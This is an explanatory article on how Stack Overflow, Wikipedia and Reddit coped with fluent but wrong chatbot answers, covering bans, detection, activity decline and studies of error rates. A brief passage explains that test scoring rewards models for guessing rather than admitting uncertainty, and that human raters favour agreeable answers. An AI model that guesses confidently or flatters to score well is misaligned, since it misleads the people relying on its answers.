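# What online communities learned from policing plausible but wrong machine-written answers

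## How online communities check what members post

Question-and-answer sites, wikis and discussion forums usually publish what their members write at once, without an editor reading it first. Other members find the mistakes afterwards. Wikipedia grew this way, and so did Stack Overflow, one of the largest collections of programming advice. Checking posts this way depends on unpaid readers having enough time. For most of their history, these sites also benefited, less obviously, from the work it took to write a convincing post, because people who knew nothing about a subject mostly did not bother.

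ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, removed much of that work. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to write fluent prose or code on request. Members of many communities soon began posting its output as their own. Machine-written text, meaning text that comes mainly from a large language model no matter who posts it, reads well and is sometimes right, but finding an error in it can take far longer than producing it did.

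### Votes, citations and reports

On Stack Overflow, a member asks a programming question, others answer, and readers vote each answer up or down. An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. The asker can also mark one answer as accepted. The answerer earns ten reputation points for an upvote and fifteen for an acceptance, and members gain powers as their reputation grows. Under the scale in Stack Overflow's *A Theory of Moderation* (2009), a member with 15 points could flag a post for attention, one with 2,000 could edit anyone's text, and one with 10,000 could vote to delete questions. A few moderators, whom the company calls "human exception handlers," rank above these members and handle cases that should not normally arise.

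Members with fewer than 2,000 points can still propose edits, which wait in a queue until two reviewers approve or two reject them. Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow*, studied 3.9 million such proposals, of which reviewers had rejected about 16%. They also built a program that ranks proposals by their risk of rejection. At one setting, reviewers would look first at 52% of the proposals and catch 81% of the bad ones. At a stricter setting, they would look first at 15% and catch 42%.

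Votes and acceptances are weaker evidence of an answer's quality than they appear. *Quality-aware skill translation models for expert finding on StackOverflow* (2019) notes that an acceptance means only that the answer worked for the person who asked. Before ChatGPT, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, examined 536 accepted answers containing security code and found 239 of them insecure. Across all the answers they labelled, the insecure ones had an average score of 14 and the secure ones 5. The sample covers Java security code that recurs in near-copies across the site, which few readers can judge, so it is a poor guide to Stack Overflow's overall error rate. But the scores suggest that people vote for code that appears to work, whether or not it is secure. For example, code that accepts every security certificate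 makes an error message go away, and a reader may not notice the risk.

Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit almost any article, but its verifiability policy requires that other people be able to check that the information comes from a reliable published source. An editor's own certainty does not count. The editor who adds a claim must supply a source that directly supports it. Anyone else can tag an unsourced claim "citation needed", or tag a claim "failed verification" if the cited source does not contain it. Editors may also delete the material. The rule lets someone who knows nothing about a subject catch an error by opening the source, but a footnote does not show whether anyone has done so.

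Reddit is a collection of separate forums, called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. Members report posts that break the rules. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023), an interview study with fifteen moderators, quotes a moderator of r/news as saying, "The first line of defense is the users themselves." A programmable bot, automoderator, also scans every new post for patterns the moderators have chosen, and Reddit's staff step in when an attack is too large for volunteers. No step specifically tests whether a claim is true, so the removal of a false answer depends on someone who knows better reading and reporting it.

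### What good writing used to show

None of these communities has enough careful readers to check every post, so readers rely on outward signs. *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021) found that the answerer's reputation and the length of the code were among the features that best distinguished accepted answers on Stack Overflow. Sage Ross, a longtime Wikipedia editor, says in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that editors have traditionally judged a newcomer by whether the writing is coherent and shows familiarity with the subject. A Reddit moderator whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed dismissed machine-written posts as "low effort content", treating effort as a mark of value.

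These shortcuts were reasonable when a good-looking text took effort to make. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that the time and expertise needed to write a plausible scientific paper kept many unreliable ones from appearing, and so acted as a rough filter that nobody had designed.

Two studies give direct evidence that impressive writing now works less well as a filter. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and took later publication in a journal or conference as a rough proxy for quality. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers written without a model, but a worse chance among papers that showed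 signs of a model's help. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The method for spotting a model's help is imperfect and the study cannot establish causes, but a reviewer who still took complex prose as a sign of quality would have tended to favour the weaker model-assisted papers. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) reports something similar for job applications on an online platform. Before AI writing tools, applicants who put in more effort produced stronger-looking applications, but when applicants used the platform's own tool, the low-effort applications looked stronger.

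### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

A large language model learns the patterns of its training text and produces new text with similar patterns. Every sentence in the training text is an example of grammar and tone, but very few sentences contain any one obscure fact. A model can therefore learn to write like an expert long before it has learned everything an expert would know.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives this a mathematical form. A model can learn the rules of spelling and apply them to new cases, but birthdays follow no rule. If a person's birthday appears once in the training text or not at all, nothing else in the text helps the model work it out, even though the model has learned what a birthday looks like. The analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least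 about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that is unsure can only score by guessing. When they asked one leading model three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Developers also train models on human ratings of their answers, which may add to the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them.

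Models have improved a great deal since 2022, and the kinds of errors they make have changed. By September 2026, according to Wiki Education, Ross's main complaint had shifted from factual errors to sourcing. Models could by then state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but they usually failed to connect a particular claim to a particular source.

### One minute to write, twenty to refute

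In an invented example, a member of a programming site asks how to make a file-upload library resume an interrupted upload. Within a minute, another member pastes the question into a chatbot and posts the reply. The reply recommends adding the line `resume_partial = true` to the configuration file, explains what the setting does, and warns that older versions lack it. No version has this setting, but the library skips lines it does not recognise, so the asker adds it, sees no error message and accepts the answer.

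A reader who knows the library doesn't recognize the name of the setting. Reading the answer and searching the documentation takes five minutes, but doesn't settle the question because documentation is often incomplete. Searching the release notes and source code for the name and a few likely variants takes seven more. The reader then spends five minutes installing the library, interrupting an upload and watching it start from zero, and another three writing a comment to explain the problem. Much of the twenty minutes goes to showing that the setting doesn't exist, because the reader has to look everywhere it might be. One line of documentation would have been enough to confirm a real setting.

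Right answers need checking too, because nobody knows beforehand which ones they are. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that every check takes twenty minutes. A site with a hundred volunteers who each give half an hour a day has 3,000 minutes, enough for 150 checks. At 50 doubtful answers a day the volunteers keep up easily. At 300 they miss half, and the backlog grows by more than a thousand a week. Five people with a chatbot and a free hour each can produce those 300 answers. If better tools halved the checking time, the hundred volunteers could just keep pace with the five, but not with ten. Ma states the general condition, which applies to a website as well as to science:

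checking time per post × number of posts ≤ total time the checkers have

*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026), a paper about open-source software, calls the underlying gap generation–verification asymmetry, meaning that the effort of producing one more contribution falls faster than the effort of assessing it. A moderator of r/AskHistorians described the same gap to Lloyd and colleagues, saying that members could paste in an answer very quickly, but a moderator then had to read all of it. The strain also compounds. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) argues that reviewers short of time miss more defects because generated code has a superficial competence that makes it look correct.

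A community in this position can slow down posting, or make posters supply the evidence, as Wikipedia does. It can also sort posts before anyone checks them, using a sign that takes little effort to spot. Many moderators chose to sort posts by whether a machine had written them.

### Who wrote it, and whether it is right

Whether a machine wrote a post and whether the post is correct are separate questions, and every combination of answers occurs. People wrote the insecure code that Fischer and colleagues found. On the Python language's forum, a member who started a discussion titled *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)* acknowledged that the apparent ChatGPT answers there were sometimes correct and helpful. Authorship is evidence about correctness only to the extent that machine-written posts are wrong more often than human ones on a given site at a given time. That difference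 can shrink as models improve, so a rule based on it can go out of date.

Moderators had practical reasons to check whether a machine wrote a post instead of whether the post was correct. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can spot a stock phrase, or an account that posts ten long answers in ten minutes. One conclusion about an account can also settle what to do with dozens of its posts, while correctness has to be checked post by post. Stack Overflow's moderators gave similar reasons for temporarily banning ChatGPT answers, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*. They said the answers were often wrong but looked right, and that checking them took a detailed read by someone who knew the subject.

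Four of the fifteen moderators in the Reddit study also reasoned in the other direction, taking false or incoherent content as a sign that a machine had written it. In r/museum, for instance, a sixteenth-century French painter nobody had heard of would raise suspicion. This catches some machine-written posts, but a person who makes an odd mistake may also be accused of using a chatbot. Wikipedia's guide to the signs of AI writing is more careful. It describes them as "potential signs of a problem, not the problem itself", as quoted in Literary Hub's *Here's a handy guide to help you spot AI writing*. According to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*, the guide also warns that people use the same phrasing, since the models learned it from human writing.

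Some communities care about authorship in itself. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, where members explain difficult subjects simply, told Lloyd and colleagues that even an accurate machine-written answer missed the point, because the forum exists for people to write in their own words. A rule against machine-written text there protects that purpose directly rather than serving as a proxy for something else, such as accuracy, but moderators still have to enforce it.

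Anyone who enforces such a rule can err in two directions, and so can a detector, software that estimates whether a text is machine-written. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the moderator or detector wrongly marks as machine-written. The false negative rate is the share of machine-written texts that pass as human. Neither figure tells a moderator how likely a particular flag is to be right. For that the moderator needs the precision, the share of flagged texts that really are machine-written, and precision depends on the base rate as well: the share of all posts that are machine-written before anyone applies a test. Writing b for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate:

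precision = b × (1 − FNR) / [b × (1 − FNR) + (1 − b) × FPR]

The numerator counts the machine-written posts that the test catches, and the denominator adds the human posts that it flags by mistake. Where machine-written posts are rare, even a small false positive rate can mean that most flagged posts are human, because there are so many more human posts to flag. The same detector can therefore be useful on one site and harmful on another. All of these quantities concern who wrote a post, not whether it is correct, so even a perfect detector would let through every wrong answer that a person wrote.

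Checking correctness directly often means non-expert verification, which is judging whether an answer is right without the knowledge needed to produce it. A Wikipedia editor does this by comparing a sentence with the page it cites. A moderator checking code in an unfamiliar programming language has much less information to judge by.

AI safety researchers study a general form of this problem. Their work on scalable oversight develops methods for supervising AI systems on tasks where people cannot easily judge the output. In laboratory experiments, the researchers usually know the right answer, so they can count the mistakes made by whoever judges the output. Moderators have no list of right answers to check against and often never find out which of their decisions were wrong.

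## Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT answers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By 5 December, Stack Overflow's moderators, who are volunteers elected by the site's members, had banned ChatGPT answers. They announced the ban on Meta, the forum where members discuss how the site is run. By their account, members had already posted thousands of these answers, far more than volunteers could read closely.

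The moderators called the ban temporary. ITPro reported that it was meant to slow the rise in such answers, and Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* says it would last at least until the moderators had worked out how to handle the situation. Five days had left little time to debate a permanent rule, but members clearly approved of the ban. The announcement reached a score of 5,249, the highest ever recorded on Meta according to *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026).

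### The moderators' argument

The case for banning ChatGPT answers from Stack Overflow was that they were often wrong, looked good, took almost no effort to make and needed an expert's close reading to refute. Errors alone were not enough to justify a ban, because people had always posted wrong answers on the site. It might have coped if any one of the four claims had been false, since readers can vote down an answer that looks wrong, and experts can keep up with plausible errors that arrive slowly.

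In the passage that Vice quotes, the moderators also wrote that many of the people posting were trying out ChatGPT "without the expertise or willingness to verify that the answer is correct". A programmer who answers from experience has usually done some of the checking already, perhaps by running the code at work, but someone who pastes an answer without understanding it leaves all the checking to readers.

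The moderators concluded that posting ChatGPT's answers was "substantially harmful" to the site because, on average, too few of them were correct. They did not give a measured error rate. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) later tested ChatGPT on the site's questions and found that more than half of its answers were incorrect.

### Why the ban covers correct answers

The ban applied to users as well as posts. The moderators would sanction anyone they believed had used ChatGPT, "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable". This meant they didn't have to judge posts one by one, and suspending an account also prevented further answers from it.

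Sanctions also give posters more to lose. If a moderator only deletes a pasted answer, the poster loses a minute's work and can paste another. Under the current rules, set out on Stack Overflow's help page *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, the poster will probably lose the answer and any reputation points it earned. A warning may follow, and repeat offenders risk suspension. The weakness of this approach is that moderators must decide whether a person or a machine wrote a text. A dispute over how well they could do so led to a moderators' strike in 2023.

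The ban extends to people who write an answer themselves and have a chatbot reword it, because the help page defines generated content as anything a tool has crafted "in part or in whole". Stack Exchange's *Proposed changes to Help Center articles to include mention of AI-generated content* (2024), a set of draft rules from the company that runs Stack Overflow and its sister sites, cautions that a tool that edits or translates a text can add information that the original did not contain. Reworded text also looks much like generated text, so if the site allowed rewording, anyone accused of pasting a generated answer could claim to have only reworded their own. The rule is probably hardest on people who know their subject but struggle to write in English.

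The ban can punish members for posting good answers. If a little over half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, a large minority were right, and a member could be suspended for posting one even after running the code and confirming that it worked. The moderators' reasoning about averages suggests a justification for banning them all, which is that nobody could pick out the good answers without doing the reading that the ban was meant to save. Stack Overflow now gives further reasons on its help page: askers expect a person to have written and vetted the answer, they could have asked a chatbot themselves if they wanted its opinion, and the tools cannot cite their sources to the site's standard.

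This reply is convincing for answers that nobody has tested, but weaker when the member posting the answer has run the code. The asker would not have got that test from the chatbot, and later readers who arrive from a search engine would benefit from it too. But a moderator usually cannot tell from the post whether anyone ran the code. The newer reasons also depend less on how often models are wrong, and better models even strengthen the argument that askers can get such answers without Stack Overflow.

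### Why votes did not filter the answers

Voting was supposed to push bad answers down the page. There is little direct evidence of how well this worked on the first wave of ChatGPT answers, partly because moderators delete the ones they identify and the site's main public data leave out deleted posts. Evidence about voting in general suggests several reasons it would have worked poorly.

The people best placed to notice that an answer fails often cannot record it. According to Scholtz and colleagues, a member needs 15 reputation points to vote an answer up, 50 to comment and 125 to vote one down. A newcomer who tries a pasted answer that doesn't work may therefore have no way to warn the next reader. Votes also take time to build up, and until somebody votes, a wrong answer has the same score of zero as a right one. Researchers who use scores to measure quality may wait five weeks before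 reading them, whereas the flood that led to the ban took five days.

Voters can also be mistaken. The insecure Java answers described earlier scored higher on average than the secure ones, and participants in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* sometimes preferred an incorrect ChatGPT answer because it was well phrased and sounded confident.

The best evidence on scores across the whole site comes from *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024, PNAS Nexus). The study sorted answers by whether their score after five weeks was positive, zero or negative, and the trends in the three shares did not change after ChatGPT's release. This could mean that voters failed to notice the machine-written answers, or that moderators removed most of them before they could affect the totals. The ban does seem to have changed what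 people posted. *Unraveling the Impact*, which compared Stack Overflow with Reddit, found that Stack Overflow's users wrote their answers differently after the restriction.

### Rules on the other Stack Exchange sites

Stack Overflow belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from mathematics to pets. The December ban applied only to Stack Overflow, and the network let the volunteers on each site decide for themselves, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). On 17 December, Robert Columbia began collecting the results in *Is there a list of ChatGPT or other AI-related discussions and policies* (2022). In January, a company employee who had been reading the discussions said that opinions varied from site to site.

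On Server Fault, the network's site for system administrators, a moderator announced in *ChatGPT answers not permitted* that such answers would lead to deletion and suspension. The moderator admitted that nobody had yet discussed the policy and that the moderators had little time to investigate suspected posts. A later help page instead follows the network's template for sites that allow machine-written text if the poster acknowledges it.

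That template dates from February 2024, when the company made acknowledgement the default across the network. Posters must name the tool they used and make clear which parts it wrote. Posting many such answers in a short time can still break the rules, even if every one is labelled. Sites could choose a ban instead if their members preferred it, and Stack Exchange listed 25 that had, including Ask Ubuntu, Mathematics, Academia, Code Review, Latin and Movies & TV. The company based both templates on Stack Overflow's existing page.

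A rule that requires posters to acknowledge machine-written answers lets readers decide how carefully to check them. An honest poster who has tested a chatbot's answer can share it without risking suspension. But the rule does little about people who hide their use of a chatbot, and moderators still have to recognise their posts. MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, lets members use a model for "cosmetic or linguistic issues" but not for the core mathematics, so it allows the rewording that Stack Overflow forbids.

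Stack Overflow's ban was still in force in July 2026, more than three and a half years after the moderators introduced it as a temporary measure. The help page no longer calls it temporary, and it covers all generative AI tools, with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as examples. Meanwhile, the company has built a business on the same technology. In May 2024 it announced a deal that gave OpenAI access to the site's content for training models, and members voted the announcement down to a score of −1,065, Scholtz and colleagues report. The ban and the deal are fairly easy to reconcile, since a model developer would be paying for answers written by people.

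### The fall in activity after ChatGPT

While moderators were removing ChatGPT's answers, many programmers stopped asking questions on the site. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted about 60,000 questions and answers a week before ChatGPT's release and about 40,000 six months later. The site had already been shrinking, from roughly 110,000 posts a week in 2016, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate ChatGPT's effect.

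They therefore compared Stack Overflow with four sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two were the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The others were Mathematics and MathOverflow, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. The model, with weekly data from January 2022 to May 2023, was:

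log(posts on a site in a week) = site effect + week effect + β × T + error

T is 1 for Stack Overflow in the weeks after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise. The site effect accounts for some sites always being busier than others, and the week effect accounts for holidays and other events that affect every site. β measures how far Stack Overflow departed from the comparison sites after the release. The estimate was −0.163, and since e^−0.163 is about 0.85, Stack Overflow had about 15% fewer posts than expected from the comparison sites, averaged over the six months. The gap widened as more people started using ChatGPT, and had levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023. The average drop for questions alone was 10%, but that estimate is less certain.

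The authors regard 25% as a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites as well. The result also held in a check that allowed each site its own long-term trend. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) shows why such checks matter. Posts in Reddit's curiosity forums, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18% relative to similar forums after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling by about 18% a year for at least five years. The Stack Overflow comparison cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the ban, which came into force within a week of the release.

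Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that question scores on Stack Overflow barely changed after ChatGPT's release. The share of questions with negative scores stayed flat, and a small rise in well-scored questions was mostly offset by a fall in those with a score of zero. They took this to mean that the site was losing good posts along with bad ones, since scores should have risen if programmers had taken only their easy or careless questions to ChatGPT. They acknowledged, though, that votes capture only part of quality. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites contrary work, which found that questions asked after the release were more complex and better documented. Both findings could be true, since a harder question does not necessarily attract more votes.

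The studies also differ on which members cut back most. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that first-time posters wrote about 8% fewer posts than predicted from the comparison sites. Members with 1 to 100 earlier posts wrote over 20% fewer, and those with more than 100 wrote about 15% fewer. Another study they discuss instead found a sharp drop among new users. In their own data, experienced members cut back on answers more than on questions, which is a problem for a site that relies on the same people to check what others write.

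### Counting the questions

The later counts come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the network's database. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports the yearly totals below, and the monthly averages are calculated from those totals.

| Year | New questions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | 181,994 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | 154,605 |
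| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 111,356 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 65,709 |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 33,221 |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 9,082 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 | 1,760 |

Published question counts for the same month differ. For December 2025, Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862 questions, Futurism's *Stack Underflow* gives 3,607, and PPC Land, using data from August 2026, gives 3,314. The likely reason is that the usual query counts only questions that still exist, so a month's total shrinks as members and moderators delete some of them. For July 2026, PPC Land gives 1,442, while a programmer's blog post, *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, gives 1,346, a figure obtained from the site's official data interface. Another query, reproduced in *Stack Overflow’s forum is dead thanks to AI* (jpluimers, 2026), includes deleted questions and would give steadier totals.

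A much lower figure circulated in January 2026, when Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) put the monthly volume at about 300. That was almost certainly a count for part of a month that readers took for a whole one, since deletion cannot explain a gap that large. The query groups questions by calendar month and includes the month still in progress, and Slashdot's story appeared on 5 January. The full January total was 2,910 questions, or about 94 a day, so the site would have received roughly 300 in the first three days. By June 2026 the true monthly figure had fallen to 1,076, about half a percent of the 207,204 questions asked in March 2014, the site's busiest month.

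### How much of the fall is due to AI

The number of questions on Stack Overflow had been falling for years before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to 2014, when moderators began closing questions faster and removing more that they considered low-quality. In 2018 one of the company's own executives wrote that too many people found the site hostile or elitist. Jpluimers suggests other reasons, including that people had already asked most of the basic questions and that discussion had moved to GitHub, where programmers share code.

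A rough projection suggests that these older trends explain only part of the later collapse. Between 2016 and 2022 the yearly number of questions fell by an average of about 8% a year. If that had continued, the site would have received about 1,045,000 questions in 2025. After the pandemic peak of 2020 the decline was steeper, about 15% a year, and at that rate the 2025 total would have been about 817,000. The actual total was 108,981. On these assumptions, the earlier trend explains between a quarter and two-fifths of the fall from 2022 to 2025, and something new explains the rest.

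Chatbots and AI coding tools are the obvious explanation for the decline, and the pattern across programming languages supports it. Models have seen the most examples of popular languages, and posts about Python and JavaScript were among those that fell furthest in del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' data. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) also found larger falls, relative to the earlier trend, in languages with more past questions. However, the number of past questions accounts for only 23% of the variation between the 30 languages. Popular languages would also have suffered most if people had run out of new things to ask, but that would not explain why the decline steepened so abruptly after November 2022. Unfriendly moderation would not explain it either, because it was already a familiar complaint when the site was still receiving well over a million questions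 a year.

Still, AI did not cause all of the decline beyond the old trend. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, notes that the 2023 strike and the changes in AI policy also disrupted the site, so the fall after 2022 "cannot be attributed to generative AI alone". The shrinking itself may also drive people away, because askers whose questions go unanswered have little reason to return. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose not to extend the comparison that produced the 25% estimate beyond May 2023. Capable models had since become available in Russia and China and had become much better at mathematics, which left no comparison site that AI had barely touched. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the later decline AI caused.

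## A study of how programmers judged ChatGPT's answers

In 2023, Samia Kabir and three colleagues at Purdue University measured ChatGPT's error rate on programming questions, which Stack Overflow's moderators had not given when they banned its answers. For their paper, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, the researchers put 517 of the site's questions to ChatGPT and checked the answers themselves. They then gave some of the answers to twelve programmers, without saying which came from ChatGPT, to see whether readers would notice the mistakes.

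### Checking 517 answers

The questions came from a March 2023 copy of Stack Overflow's database. The researchers chose similar numbers of questions from the most viewed tenth, the middle and the least viewed tenth, and similar numbers from before and after ChatGPT's release. About a third were about concepts, a third asked how to do something, and a third asked why some code was failing. The researchers pasted each question's title, text and tags into a new session of the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on the GPT-3.5 model at the time, and kept the first answer.

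Two of the researchers labelled the answers sentence by sentence, using the accepted human answer, official documentation and tutorials as references. At first they disagreed so often that they had to rewrite their definitions before they could divide up the remaining answers. The labelling took about 216 hours of work, or 25 minutes per answer.

The researchers counted an answer as correct only if no sentence in it contained an error, and 52% of the answers failed that test. Under this strict standard, a working solution with one misused term fails just as an answer with an invented function does. The researchers judged consistency and length separately. In some respect, 78% of the answers differed from the accepted one, but a different answer can still be right, and almost half of the correct debugging answers reached the same result by another route. The researchers also marked 77% of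 the answers as containing repetition, irrelevant material or unnecessary detail.

### How the answers went wrong

Of the faulty answers, 54% had conceptual errors, meaning that they missed the point of the question. For instance, one person wrote that the "file upload area" of a web page was not working. The problem was in the page's upload box, but ChatGPT wrote about file paths and how to find a file on a computer. Factual errors, such as invented links or false claims about what a function does, appeared in 36% of the faulty answers, code errors in 28% and misused terms in 12%. Some answers had more than one kind of error.

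Few of the code errors were easy to see. Only 2% were syntax errors, which usually stop a program from running, while 48% were faulty logic and 39% were wrong uses of a library or function.

In one example, a C++ program stored values in a list with ten places, numbered 0 to 9, and crashed instead of rejecting a number outside that range. The mistake was in the line that let numbers through, `if(i>=0||i<10)`. The symbol `||` means "or", and every number is either at least 0 or less than 10, so the program tried to write to places that did not exist. The accepted answer replaced "or" with "and". ChatGPT instead attributed the crash to a later line, which correctly stopped the program if the number was below 0 or at least 10, and changed "or" to "and" there. No number is both, as ChatGPT's own explanation stated, so the new line would never stop the program, and the original mistake would remain.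 Testing the new version with a valid number such as 5 would reveal neither problem.

ChatGPT did worse on obscure and recent questions. Its answers contained errors for 45% of the most viewed questions and 58% of the least viewed. The error rate was 47% for questions posted before its release and 58% for later ones. Kabir and colleagues attribute these differences to ChatGPT having seen more about popular and older topics in training. The figure for later questions probably better reflects what moderators faced, because members could post ChatGPT's answers to new questions as they came in.

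### Twelve programmers with twenty minutes each

Eleven of the twelve participants were students and one was a software engineer. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human one, in random order and identical formatting. They rated both, then said which they preferred and which they thought ChatGPT had written. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but they could not look the question up on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight available questions wrongly. Each participant got through about five questions in twenty minutes.

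The participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35% of the time. They overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's incorrect answers 39% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so if participants had ignored correctness, about 62% of the ones they preferred would have been wrong. Those who chose ChatGPT's answers were therefore not singling out the correct ones.

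When asked why they had missed errors, seven participants said the explanations seemed logical and the solutions were thorough and easy to read. Some also liked the polite, textbook tone, and one said of an answer, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing errors in it.

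The participants identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, mostly from its style and length, but noticed the wrong answers only 61% of the time. Moderators have a harder job, because a suspicious post does not come with a human answer to the same question for comparison.

Kabir and colleagues observed that participants often missed errors when checking an answer meant running code or reading long documentation, but they do not give separate detection rates for conceptual, factual and code errors. All twelve participants ran code from at least one answer, and seven searched for unfamiliar terms and read the documentation. The study did not compare detection rates with and without these checks, so it cannot show how much they helped.

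### How much weight the figures can bear

The user study was small, so the 39% figure would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points even if all 56 pairs of answers had given independent judgements of a wrong answer. The real uncertainty is larger, because some of ChatGPT's answers were correct and each person judged several questions. Having only 20 minutes may have made participants miss more mistakes. But they also had a human answer beside ChatGPT's, and four of them said they compared the two to find mistakes, so they may have missed fewer than people who see only the wrong answer.

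The 52% error rate comes from a larger sample, but it is not an estimate for Stack Overflow as a whole because the researchers deliberately included many very popular and very unpopular questions. They also did not count errors in the human answers. On privacy questions, a 2023 comparison summarised in *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) found that 74% of human answers and 71% of ChatGPT's were accurate, so the gap may have been small on some subjects. An accepted answer is also not always the best one. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) reports that people choosing between two answers, without seeing who wrote them, agreed with the site's choice 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

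GPT-3.5, the model tested, was already out of date when the paper appeared. Kabir and colleagues also tried its successor, GPT-4, on 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly, and it got six right. If GPT-4 corrected the same share of wrong answers across the sample and made no new mistakes, the error rate would fall from 52% to about 37%. Models have become much better since then, so neither rate describes current ones.

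### Answers from newer models

The closest repeat of this study with recent models is *When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 363 Stack Overflow questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design circuits, and gave each one to GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1, DeepSeek-V4 or Qwen3.5. Nineteen engineers then compared the models' answers with the accepted ones. The models' answers fully covered the accepted answer in 51% of cases, partly in 41% and not at all in 8%. The researchers stress that these figures are not error rates, because an answer can solve the problem another way.

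The engineers still marked 69% of the models' answers as padded, compared with 6% of the human ones. But they found the model's answer more readable in 58% of cases and the human one in 35%. Readability is a narrower measure than the overall preference the Purdue participants gave, and the engineers could see which answer came from a model.

*Between the Commits* (2026) is a closer match to the Purdue standard. It examined Claude's statements to a user while one program was being built. Roughly one response in four or five contained at least one inaccuracy. Claude was right 94% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, but 79% when it proposed a design fix. Evidence from a single program cannot establish a general error rate, and a coding assistant that can inspect the program has more information than someone answering a forum post.

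Old Stack Overflow questions have also become a poor test of language models. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about whole software projects, and concluded that much of their success probably came from training on the same questions and answers. Repeating the Purdue study fairly would require new questions, and the site now receives very few.

### Whether running the code helps

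Later experiments help explain why the Purdue participants could run code and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers produce short Python functions with a coding agent, a program that writes and edits code on request. In a third of the tasks, the researchers planted a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. They had warned everyone that those tests covered only the basics, but participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%.

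In 65 of the 71 tasks, the programmers did some checking beyond the supplied tests. A check aimed at a particular requirement produced evidence of the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those they failed to see what the evidence meant. Running the code helps if the programmer has thought of the right thing to try. In one task, for example, the code ignored refunds when it added up a member's charges. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

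Participants rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. They spent about six minutes on those tasks, compared with eleven on the ones where they fixed it.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested judgement more directly in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions and machine-written assertions, lines of code that check whether a function's result meets some condition. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident about both. Adding an explanation in plain English did not improve their accuracy. When an explanation left out one of the conditions, they were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with none. This supports what the Purdue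 participants said about being persuaded by ChatGPT's explanations, although these assertions also came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

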